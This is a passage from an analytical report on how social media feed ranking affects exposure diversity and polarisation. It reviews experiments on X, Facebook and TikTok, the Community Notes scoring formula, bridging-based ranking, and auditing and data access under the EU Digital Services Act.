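The Facebook experiments classified most posts by their source. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users about the posts themselves. In February 2023 they recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated every tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

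Ranked tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than chronological ones, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by the same amount. The largest differences were in anger, which was 0.47 standard deviations higher in ranked tweets overall and 0.75 higher among political tweets alone. Readers also felt worse about these opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less.

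Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. If clusters had been defined by political lean, the engagement ranking would probably have scored higher on cross-cluster reach than this third feed, because the measure does not distinguish a reasoned argument from an insult.

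Making a feed less hostile may not always mean showing people more from their own side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those less hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and people saw no more from their own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, so a platform with a larger pool might find more tweets that are both civil and from the other side. The audit covered only one moment, so it could not show whether feeds were narrowing.

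### Turning the ranking on

Most people in the Facebook experiments had used ranked feeds for years before researchers switched the ranking off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching ranking off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study, and half of that group switched to the ranked feed.

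Volunteers also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Share of posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed added posts from accounts people did not follow. Contrary to the usual account of filter bubbles, it also showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts. These made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones. For Republicans and independents, the share was 54.2 per cent in ranked feeds and 52.4 per cent in chronological ones.

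If these two groups were the same size and saw equal amounts of political content, Democrats would account for about 9 per cent of exposures to conservative posts in the chronological feed and 15 per cent in the ranked one. The split for liberal posts would hardly change. Measured cross-cluster reach would therefore rise under ranking, and someone relying on it would conclude that X's ranking had reduced sorting. They would miss that posts from news organisations halved and posts from activists increased, especially from those on the user's own side.

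Ranking also affected opinions. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved in a conservative direction on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between parties. Switching the ranking off changed none of these opinions.

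Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and they would still see those accounts in a chronological feed. This could also explain why switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no effect on attitudes. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Reweighting the sample to match on age, education and similar traits did not change the results.

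Following also complicates the choice of baseline for cross-cluster reach. A chronological feed is meant to show what people would see without ranking. But after seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. An analyst who compared ranked and chronological feeds at that point would attribute those extra posts to users' own choices and understate the effect of ranking.

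### Hostile posts and who sees them

A feed can change how people feel about their political opponents without any deliberate change in how widely posts spread. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of X users without the company's help. The 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days.

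A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and hatred of the other party. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

Seeing 91.2 per cent fewer hostile posts made participants warmer towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and seeing 23.1 per cent more made them cooler by 2.48 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties, though they did not test whether the changes lasted beyond the study. Time spent on X and rates of liking and resharing did not change significantly.

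Cross-cluster reach would probably have missed this too, because the extension selected posts by what they expressed, not by how their audiences were spread. When Facebook removed a third of people's like-minded content, their attitudes did not measurably change, whereas removing hostile posts on X had an effect within a week. The platforms, years and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that the tone of political posts may matter more for hostility than which side they come from. Other researchers have tried ranking posts by whether people on both sides approve of them.

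### The other nine-tenths of the feed

Political content made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median American saw on Facebook in 2020, and news made up 6.7 per cent. Yet most of the evidence above concerns politics. The Spotify, news app and WeChat studies covered more than politics, but none measured how many clusters an item reached.

A recent experiment on an unnamed short-video platform shows how a feed can stay narrow without anyone wanting it to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

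Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The campaign provided the missing data, and the recommender then showed more related videos. This is the reverse of the anime example, since a category that had been nearly absent from a feed came back. But the experiment does not show whether those feeds became more varied overall or just moved towards celebrities.

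Users may find it hard to make such corrections themselves. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used test accounts to send TikTok different signals. Both viewing time and explicit feedback changed how much personalised content appeared. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to stop unwanted videos, though the option is hard to find in TikTok's interface. These results are relevant to diet narrowing, but test accounts cannot show how a video's real audience is spread across groups.

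Research on YouTube has focused on whether recommendations lead people to extreme political channels. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached these channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that users' own choices play a part alongside the recommender.

There is even less evidence on convergence. Posts in X's ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This is consistent with a feed that shows everyone the same popular posts, but Gauthier and colleagues did not report how much different users' feeds overlapped.

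*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulates a loss of variety that such a study might need to detect. Ranking a TikTok-like feed by popularity instead of recency cut exposure breadth, the share of messages that anyone saw, from 16.9 to 0.2 per cent. The typical message that was seen reached 4,563 simulated users instead of about 10. Measuring only cross-cluster reach could miss this loss, as in the popularity-ranked simulation described earlier.

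## Is wider reach the outcome we should want?

X's ranked feed probably had higher cross-cluster reach than its chronological one, but with fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists. Whether a platform should aim for this kind of increase depends on what "bridging" means, since people use the word for showing a post across groups, getting people in several groups to notice it, and winning their approval.

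### Shown, noticed or approved

Suppose a nurse posts about a pay dispute at the hospital, and the platform shows the post to equal numbers of nurses and farmers.

| | Nurses | Farmers | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed shows them the post | 500 | 500 | 2.00 |
| They stop to read it | 200 | 20 | 1.36 |
| They like it | 100 | 2 | 1.10 |

Cross-cluster reach uses only the first row. Weak-tie theory also covers only that row, because it explains how people hear news, not whether they pay attention to it or agree with it.

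In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging by whether it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, which leaves room for productive conflict. They prefer to describe feeds as allocating attention, because people can attend to only a small part of what platforms distribute. By their definition, even the third row is only indirect evidence of bridging, since two farmers can like a post without thinking any better of nurses.

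### Paying people to follow the other side

Twitter's engagement ranking favoured angry political tweets, so much of what crosses between groups may be hostile. Even civil posts from the other side could harden people's opinions. Bail, Argyle and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018).

In October 2017, researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the opposing side, though participants did not know this in advance. Participants could earn up to another $18 through weekly quizzes that checked whether they were reading the messages.

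Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative, on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, than Republicans who did not. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. The estimate for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly was 0.60 points. This larger estimate does not by itself show that closer reading does more harm. The method attributes the whole effect to the people who complied, so a stricter test of compliance, which fewer people pass, will almost automatically produce a larger figure.

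The quizzes also show that people can miss what appears in their feeds. Of the 452 people who followed the accounts all month, only 119 answered every question correctly, even though they were being paid for their attention.

Bail and colleagues warn against concluding that opposing views always polarise people. The accounts in their study retweeted prominent partisans, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, and participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the study with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which seeing news from the other side's outlets reduced hostility between parties slightly, by about one degree on a 100-degree scale.

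The two results can both be right, because the experiments used different messengers and measured different things. A Republican can become more conservative on taxes while disliking Democrats slightly less. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content on Facebook and found no measurable change in either kind of attitude. Together, the experiments suggest that a few weeks of extra contact with the other side has small effects, which may depend on who is speaking.

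### Contact that goes well and still divides

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, describes the risk that wider reach will make people's opinions, tastes and identities line up with their party. This "partisan sorting" is different from the sorting of exposure. In his simulation, people who interact locally end up with many disagreements that cut across one another. When they interact beyond their locality, these disagreements line up along party lines, even if each conversation brings two people closer together.

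An invented example shows how this could happen. Supporters of both parties want cheap diesel in a fishing port and clean beaches in a nearby resort, so neighbours who vote differently agree on something. Then everyone goes online and starts to adopt the views of fellow party members in the other town. One party settles on diesel in both towns, and the other settles on beaches. Each conversation has reduced a disagreement, but neighbours from different parties no longer agree on either question. An analyst who defined clusters by town would have recorded a steady rise in cross-cluster reach.

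Törnberg gives a similar example in a university press release, which India Education Diary republished as *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*. He suggests that Republicans in Mississippi may be closer in outlook to the Democrats who live near them than to fellow Republicans in Texas. Local differences of this kind limit conflict between the parties.

In Tech Policy Press' *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg describes the paper as a simulation meant to capture a mechanism. It shows that contact across localities could divide a society, but not how much it has. *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, a study of American data from 1952 to 2020, supports one part of his account. Attitudes became more closely aligned with party, which could explain 53 to 63 per cent of the rise in hostility between parties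 since 1980. Demographic differences between the parties could explain at most 2.5 per cent.

But that alignment had been growing since 1972, long before social media, so other causes must have started it. The study also did not test whether distant contacts aligned people's views. Törnberg's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that more crossing is always better, but a weak reason to expect harm from any particular increase.

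### Who benefits from being seen

Some groups have good reasons to keep their conversations private. Suppose a gay teenager in a small town asks other gay teenagers how they told their parents. Showing the post to his neighbours would widen its reach and could seriously harm him.

Cross-cluster reach disadvantages small groups in another way. Suppose 2 per cent of a platform's users belong to a minority and the rest form one large cluster. The baseline is then the effective number of clusters in a random audience, which is 1.10.

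| Who sees a post by a member of the minority | Cross-cluster reach |
|---|---|
| Only the minority | 0.91 |
| A random audience, 98 per cent of it outsiders | 1.00 |
| Half the minority and half outsiders | 1.81 |

The group's complete isolation lowers the score by only 9 per cent, so someone watching the average could easily miss it. A platform that tried to maximise the score would send half of each post's exposures to outsiders, whether or not the author wanted outsiders to see it. It could also raise the score by filling the minority's feeds with the majority's posts.

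A simpler objection is that narrow reach can be harmless. Most posts about fishing tackle reach people who fish, and nobody else is worse off. Ovadya and Thorburn count the divide between librarians and people who like fishing as benign, and they describe how to distinguish such divides from harmful ones as an open problem. They also acknowledge objections to bridging itself. Some people reject any attempt to bridge a divide with groups that do not respect human rights, and others argue that destructive conflict can drive social change.

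Narrowing means a fall in reach, so if posts about fishing have always reached the same small audience, their low reach is no evidence of narrowing. An analyst can also leave out private groups and support forums, where people have chosen their audience, but shouldn't leave out every group, because political news also circulates in some large Facebook groups. With these limits, analysts can use a fall in reach as a warning about news and other matters that concern several groups of people, even though high reach isn't a good target for every post.

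### Ranking by approval

The main alternative to reach is bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls "max-min agreement", ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose 95 per cent of nurses and 30 per cent of farmers approve of one post, while 60 per cent of nurses and 55 per cent of farmers approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average. Max-min agreement ranks the second post higher, because its lowest approval rate is 55 per cent and the first post's is 30 per cent.

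Ovadya and Thorburn call this pattern "diverse approval" and compare it with "exposure diversity", in which people see items from sources they do not normally see. They consider exposure diversity a questionable way to build trust, partly because indiscriminate contact with the other side may worsen relations. This is a sound objection to using reach to measure trust, but a much weaker one to using it to measure narrowing, since a feed can be varied even if people dislike what they see in it.

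They also point out that a cat video may win diverse approval without improving political discussion. People on the left and the right may even approve of the same post because they share a prejudice against a minority, so the post would bridge the political divide at that minority's expense.

### How Community Notes separates approval from viewpoint

Community Notes on X, which began as Birdwatch in January 2021, is the best-known working example of approval across divides. Its contributors are volunteers who, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number. They write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to determine which notes everyone can see.

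Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the central equation:

predicted rating of note n by person u = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Ratings are 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The term μ is the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is how generously person u usually rates. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the person and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings. Their product is positive when the person and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score, which measures the approval not explained by generosity or shared viewpoint.

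The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, but it applies a penalty to large ones. The penalty on scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint whenever that would explain it. For a note with k ratings, the result is:

iₙ = average approval left over × k/(k + 8.97)

The penalty works like adding nine raters who contribute nothing to the note's approval, so a note needs enough ratings as well as favorable ones.

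Suppose every rater normally gives a note 0.3 and has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. If we hold those values fixed and apply Laprevotte's penalties, four notes would score as follows.

| "Helpful" ratings from one side | "Helpful" ratings from the other side | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.35 |
| 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 0.16 |
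| 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 75% | 0.17 |

In the last row, raters gave the note an average of 0.45 more than their usual rating. Shared viewpoint accounts for 0.25 of this, leaving 0.20, which the penalty reduces to 0.17. Ten more supporters on one side and ten fewer opponents on the other raise overall approval from 50 to 75 per cent but barely change the score.

X currently requires a score of at least 0.40, a note viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and other conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones. Only the second note in the table would pass the score test. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note that scores −0.08 or less counts as not helpful, and a note that scores between the two thresholds needs more ratings.

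The penalties can make a note that barely qualifies lose its place when someone rates it as helpful. Suppose the rater is generous and normally gives 0.7. Their rating adds only 0.3 to the note's total, less than the 0.40 that each extra rating must add to keep the average up.

### What the notes achieve

Earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. But X publishes only about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when roughly 80 per cent of the post's engagement has already taken place. Meta, which adopted X's approach in 2025, published only 6 per cent of proposed notes. It concluded that its system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

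Many notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every main test except the score. About a third had average ratings good enough that they would have passed if similar ratings had kept coming. But 44.3 per cent of the older notes in this third got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. A feed ranked by approval across groups would have the same problem with every new post, since nobody can approve of a post before seeing it.

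Organised raters can also interfere. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other ratings may have contributed. The report found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and one other.

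The single scale of viewpoints is a more basic limit on studying narrowing. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps only one dimension to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. If nurses and farmers vote the same way but disagree about water rights, their disagreement may not appear on the scale. A note that only nurses found helpful could then look like one with support from both sides.

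### Testing approval and civility in feeds

Choosing notes is easier than ranking a feed, because raters judge each note on the same question. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several ways of applying the idea to whole feeds. Their browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 election campaign, over a period of six months. Each person had either an unchanged feed or one of five alternatives:

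- Posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning ranked higher.
- The same posts ranked higher, and insults and moral outrage ranked lower.
- Posts that challenged political stereotypes replaced other political posts.
- Posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value replaced other posts on political or social issues.
- The feed included extra news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

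Across all five, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warm towards their own. News knowledge, well-being and empathy for the other side did not change measurably. The effect is small, and it was one of ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. But all five estimates were in the same direction.

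The fourth feed is the closest to bridging-based ranking. Its effect on hostility was not statistically significant, and people with this feed spent less time on X. This is a weak test of diverse approval because a language model predicted the approval, and because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing.

Two of the feeds reduced hostility significantly. The one that combined constructive posts with less outrage lowered it by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one with extra news lowered it by 0.044. The news result matters for the debate about reach because that feed gave people varied sources without first checking whether both sides would approve. Like the earlier Facebook experiment, this result suggests that exposure to news across political lines can do some good. But people with this feed also reported worse experiences on the platforms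 and did not know more about the news.

Piccardi and colleagues obtained a larger effect in a week by using a browser extension to move hostile political posts down X users' feeds. When participants answered questions inside the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. These emotional effects had faded by the time participants took the survey after the experiment. Only a minority of participants noticed that the extension had affected their experience.

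In the opposite test, Piccardi and colleagues showed people more hostile posts that matched their own political attitudes, and participants still became colder towards the other party. Hostility can therefore do harm without crossing between groups, and keeping the groups apart would not prevent that harm. It is unclear how far this result applies elsewhere. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, whom Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, caution that a finding about one platform may not hold on another, or on the same platform a few years later.

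### Telling people who else agrees

People usually can't tell when a post has reached across groups. A farmer who sees the nurse's post about pay doesn't know whether other farmers have seen it or what they think. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose labels that would show this. They argue that a community needs common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. Without it, someone may mistake a post popular in one narrow group for the general view.

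The proposed labels would mark two kinds of post. A bridging post has wide acceptance within a community, and its label might read "Americans agree on". A balancing post represents one side of a dispute, and its label might read "Americans are debating", with a link to the main arguments on each side. The same post can have different labels for different communities, so an American Republican might learn that a post unites Republicans but divides Americans.

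The proposal would also change the ranking to favour posts that unite a community, while giving each side of a dispute a fair share of attention. This addresses a weakness of ranking by approval alone, which tends to push down anything one side dislikes. Communities could pay to give more weight to the content they value, and the platform would subsidise emerging and underserved communities so that they could take part.

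Weyl and colleagues present a design but no experimental results. The labels depend on knowing which communities a person belongs to, which could expose the gay teenager in the earlier example even if his post stayed among friends. The payments could also favour wealthy communities if the subsidies were too small. The labels are still a useful addition to reach because they address whether people know that others have seen the same thing, which exposure counts leave out.

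### What each measure can detect

Reach and approval give different answers about the same feed, and neither always matches narrowing.

| What happens over a year | Cross-cluster reach | Approval in every cluster | Is exposure narrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and farmers begin to see more insults aimed at each other | Rises | Falls | Not necessarily |
| Nurses and farmers stop seeing each other's news | Falls | Unknown, since few outsiders see a post | Yes, by sorting |
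| Everyone comes to see the same five cat videos | Rises | Rises | Yes, by convergence |
| Nurses' and farmers' feeds both shrink to repair videos that all of them enjoy | Rises | Rises | Yes, by diet narrowing |
| Anglers see posts about fishing, as they always have | Stays low | Unknown | No |

Only reach directly measures the separation in the second row. An approval rate covers only the people who saw a post, however few. If a feed shows a nurse's post to 50,000 nurses and ten farmers, and nine of the farmers like it, the post has 90 per cent approval among farmers even though almost no farmers saw it. Community Notes partly guards against such small numbers by requiring more ratings, but it does not measure how many people on each side saw a note.

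Approval better distinguishes the first row from an exchange that people value. But ranking everything by approval in every cluster could make feeds converge. Suppose each of 20 clusters has five posts that its own members love and outsiders ignore, and another five posts are mildly popular everywhere. Max-min agreement would put those five posts at the top of every feed. Average reach would rise, but most of the 100 specialised posts would lose their audience.

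One compromise would be to count an exposure in another cluster only if people there tend to approve of the post. That would remove insults from the total, but also unwelcome news. If the nurses publish evidence that farm chemicals are polluting the town's water, farmers may dislike the post and still need to see it. Reporting reach and approval separately would show both that the post reached farmers and that they disliked it.

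## Could an outside auditor or regulator use it?

A regulator with a platform's records could calculate cross-cluster reach now, but outsiders without those records could estimate only a cruder version. Since October 2025, independent researchers have been able to request the records under European law, though the first applicants have found the process slow and demanding.

### The data and who holds them

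| What the auditor needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Every exposure: which user saw which post, when, and how far down the feed | The platform. Each user sees only their own feed |
| Whether each post was connected or unconnected content | The platform. Users can check their own follow lists |
| A cluster for every user and author, fixed before the test | Nobody, until someone draws the map. The platform holds follows and viewing histories, and a survey can supply jobs, home towns or politics |
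| A comparison feed made from the same candidate posts | Only the platform, and only if it keeps the posts it considered but did not show |
| The dates of changes to the ranking | The platform |

The comparison feed is the hardest to get. A company may see little reason to store posts that its system considered but never showed.

Published code cannot replace a platform's own logs. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 13 dead ends in the recommender code X has released, where the live system depends on a model, service, list of labels or setting missing from the release. An outsider therefore cannot reliably rerun X's ranking on a chosen set of posts. But platform logs have gaps too. Park cautions that a news app does not log everything its users see.

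### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has its strictest rules for platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the list includes services run by Meta, Google, X and TikTok, and has included Reddit since August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Four duties bear on narrowing:

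- Platforms must assess the systemic risks that their services create, including through their recommender systems, and take measures to reduce them.
- They must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year.
- They must offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which here means choosing content from what the platform knows or infers about the user.
- They must give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks, under Article 40.

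Peers's list of systemic risks includes illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, civic discourse, public health, minors and people's well-being, but not narrowing. A regulator would therefore have to show that narrowing contributes to one of the listed risks. The link to civic discourse seems easy enough to argue. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) takes Article 40 to cover the data needed to assess how large platforms' recommenders affect diversity.

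An auditor could use the feed without profiling, which any user can switch on, as a baseline, but would first need to know how it picks its posts. It could show the newest posts from followed accounts, or the most popular posts in the country. A popular post may reach every cluster, so the profiled feed would look narrow beside a feed of popular posts, even if that feed showed everyone the same few things.

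### What regulators have acted on

The enforcement case closest to narrowing exposure is against TikTok. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the company had broken the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still contest the finding.

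This is diet narrowing, and cross-cluster reach would be the wrong way to measure it. If a recommender shows the same videos about loneliness to lonely teenagers in every cluster, those videos have high reach even though each teenager's feed is narrowing towards one subject.

Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment already accepted that personalised recommendations may narrow the range of content people see. TikTok's main remedy is a set of "dispersion models", meant to break up runs of similar videos on themes that may do harm through repetition. The assessment gives no figure for how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that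 break no rules, so, as Isola objects, the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. Counting the topics in each user's feed before and after the remedy would show this.

Regulators already work with exposure counts in other cases. The European Commission referred to billions of impressions in the EU when it issued a preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). To measure cross-cluster reach, a regulator would need such counts broken down by post and by cluster.

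The Commission has also fined X, partly over researchers' access to public data, and fined AliExpress over illegal and unsafe goods. Neither decision concerned the range of content in a feed.

### What the published audits tested

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the Act, published in late 2024. The accounting firms EY and KPMG used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and checking that a control works at the time of the visit. These methods suit financial records better than a recommender that keeps learning from new data.

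All four audits covered the settings that let users change how a recommender works. On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but did not measure by how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find and change the settings. KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders during the audit period.

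TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed even though their claims had less support. This is a bad precedent for any statistical measure, because an auditor who reported reach with a margin of error might make a client look worse than an auditor who never measured reach.

None of these checks measured how varied anyone's feed was, and no published audit appears to have reported exposure diversity since. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, traced age checks, generative AI, scams, and official guidelines on protecting minors through the 2026 filings of 12 services. One of the many filings may include an audit that measures diversity, but the Act does not require one, and Solarova and colleagues note that it sets no thresholds for evidence.

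Auditors do find platforms non-compliant when they have a definite standard to apply. FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, rated the pornography site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row after the site again refused to introduce age checks across all its pages. No comparable standard exists for the range of content in a feed.

### Requesting the records

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), which contains the detailed rules for Article 40, gives examples of data that researchers can request. These include most of what the measure needs: users' relationship networks, each user's history of exposures and engagement, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on random groups of users.

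Researchers apply through a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether they qualify and, if they do, sends the platform a formal request. It can also require researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment without taking a copy away. A platform can ask for changes to the request, but commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal.

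The listed examples do not include posts that a feed evaluated but did not show. Researchers may request data outside the list, but a platform could reply that it never stored those posts, and under the rules missing data can be a reason to amend a request. An audit of ranking may therefore be possible only if a platform agrees to start saving them or a regulator requires it to.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first applications. On 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, they and a colleague asked for TikTok data on paid political content. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. For example, the team had not adequately justified the data and time periods it requested, or shown that it could keep the data secure. It had also not proved that its members worked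 at universities, because the documents were not in an official language of the regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

National regulators had received 49 data access applications from researchers by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on risks such as illegal content, opaque advertising and AI features. Many requests have to go through the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services under the strictest rules at the time (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). The law firm Matheson reported in mid-2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data for researchers.

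Getting social media data is no easier in Britain. An expert group spent a year on the subject and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

### Collecting feeds without the platform

Researchers who cannot get a platform's records can ask users for theirs, or create users of their own.

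| Method | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Donated data: people request a copy of their records from the platform and pass it on | Months of real use, including use on phones | Anything the platform leaves out of the copy, which may include posts that people scrolled past |
| Browser extensions | The posts on volunteers' screens, in order, and the effect of rearranging them | Phone apps, and anything before the volunteer installed the extension |
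| Automated test accounts | How the recommender responds to one controlled difference, such as longer viewing of one subject | What real people see, and who a post's real viewers are |

Test accounts are a good way to catch false explanations for recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor should therefore also check whether a platform labels connected and unconnected content correctly. However, small choices in test design, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result.

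None of these methods can measure the reach of an ordinary post. Suppose 2,000 volunteers record their feeds on a platform with 20 million users. If a post is shown to 10,000 of those users, on average only one volunteer will see it, and one viewer is not enough to calculate its spread across clusters.

The researchers can still estimate the cross-cluster share for all posts together, which is the fraction of all exposures in which the viewer and the author belong to different clusters. They can use volunteers' feeds as a sample of those exposures, as long as they can assign each author to a cluster.

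### How many volunteers are enough?

Suppose 30 per cent of the posts in nurses' feeds come from outside their cluster, and an auditor wants to be able to detect a fall to 27 per cent between January and June. She records 200 posts from each nurse and uses different nurses each time. The number she needs in each month is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

Here d is the fall she wants to detect, in percentage points, and s is the standard deviation of the share across nurses. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If s is 15 points and d is 3, she needs 392 nurses in January and another 392 in June.

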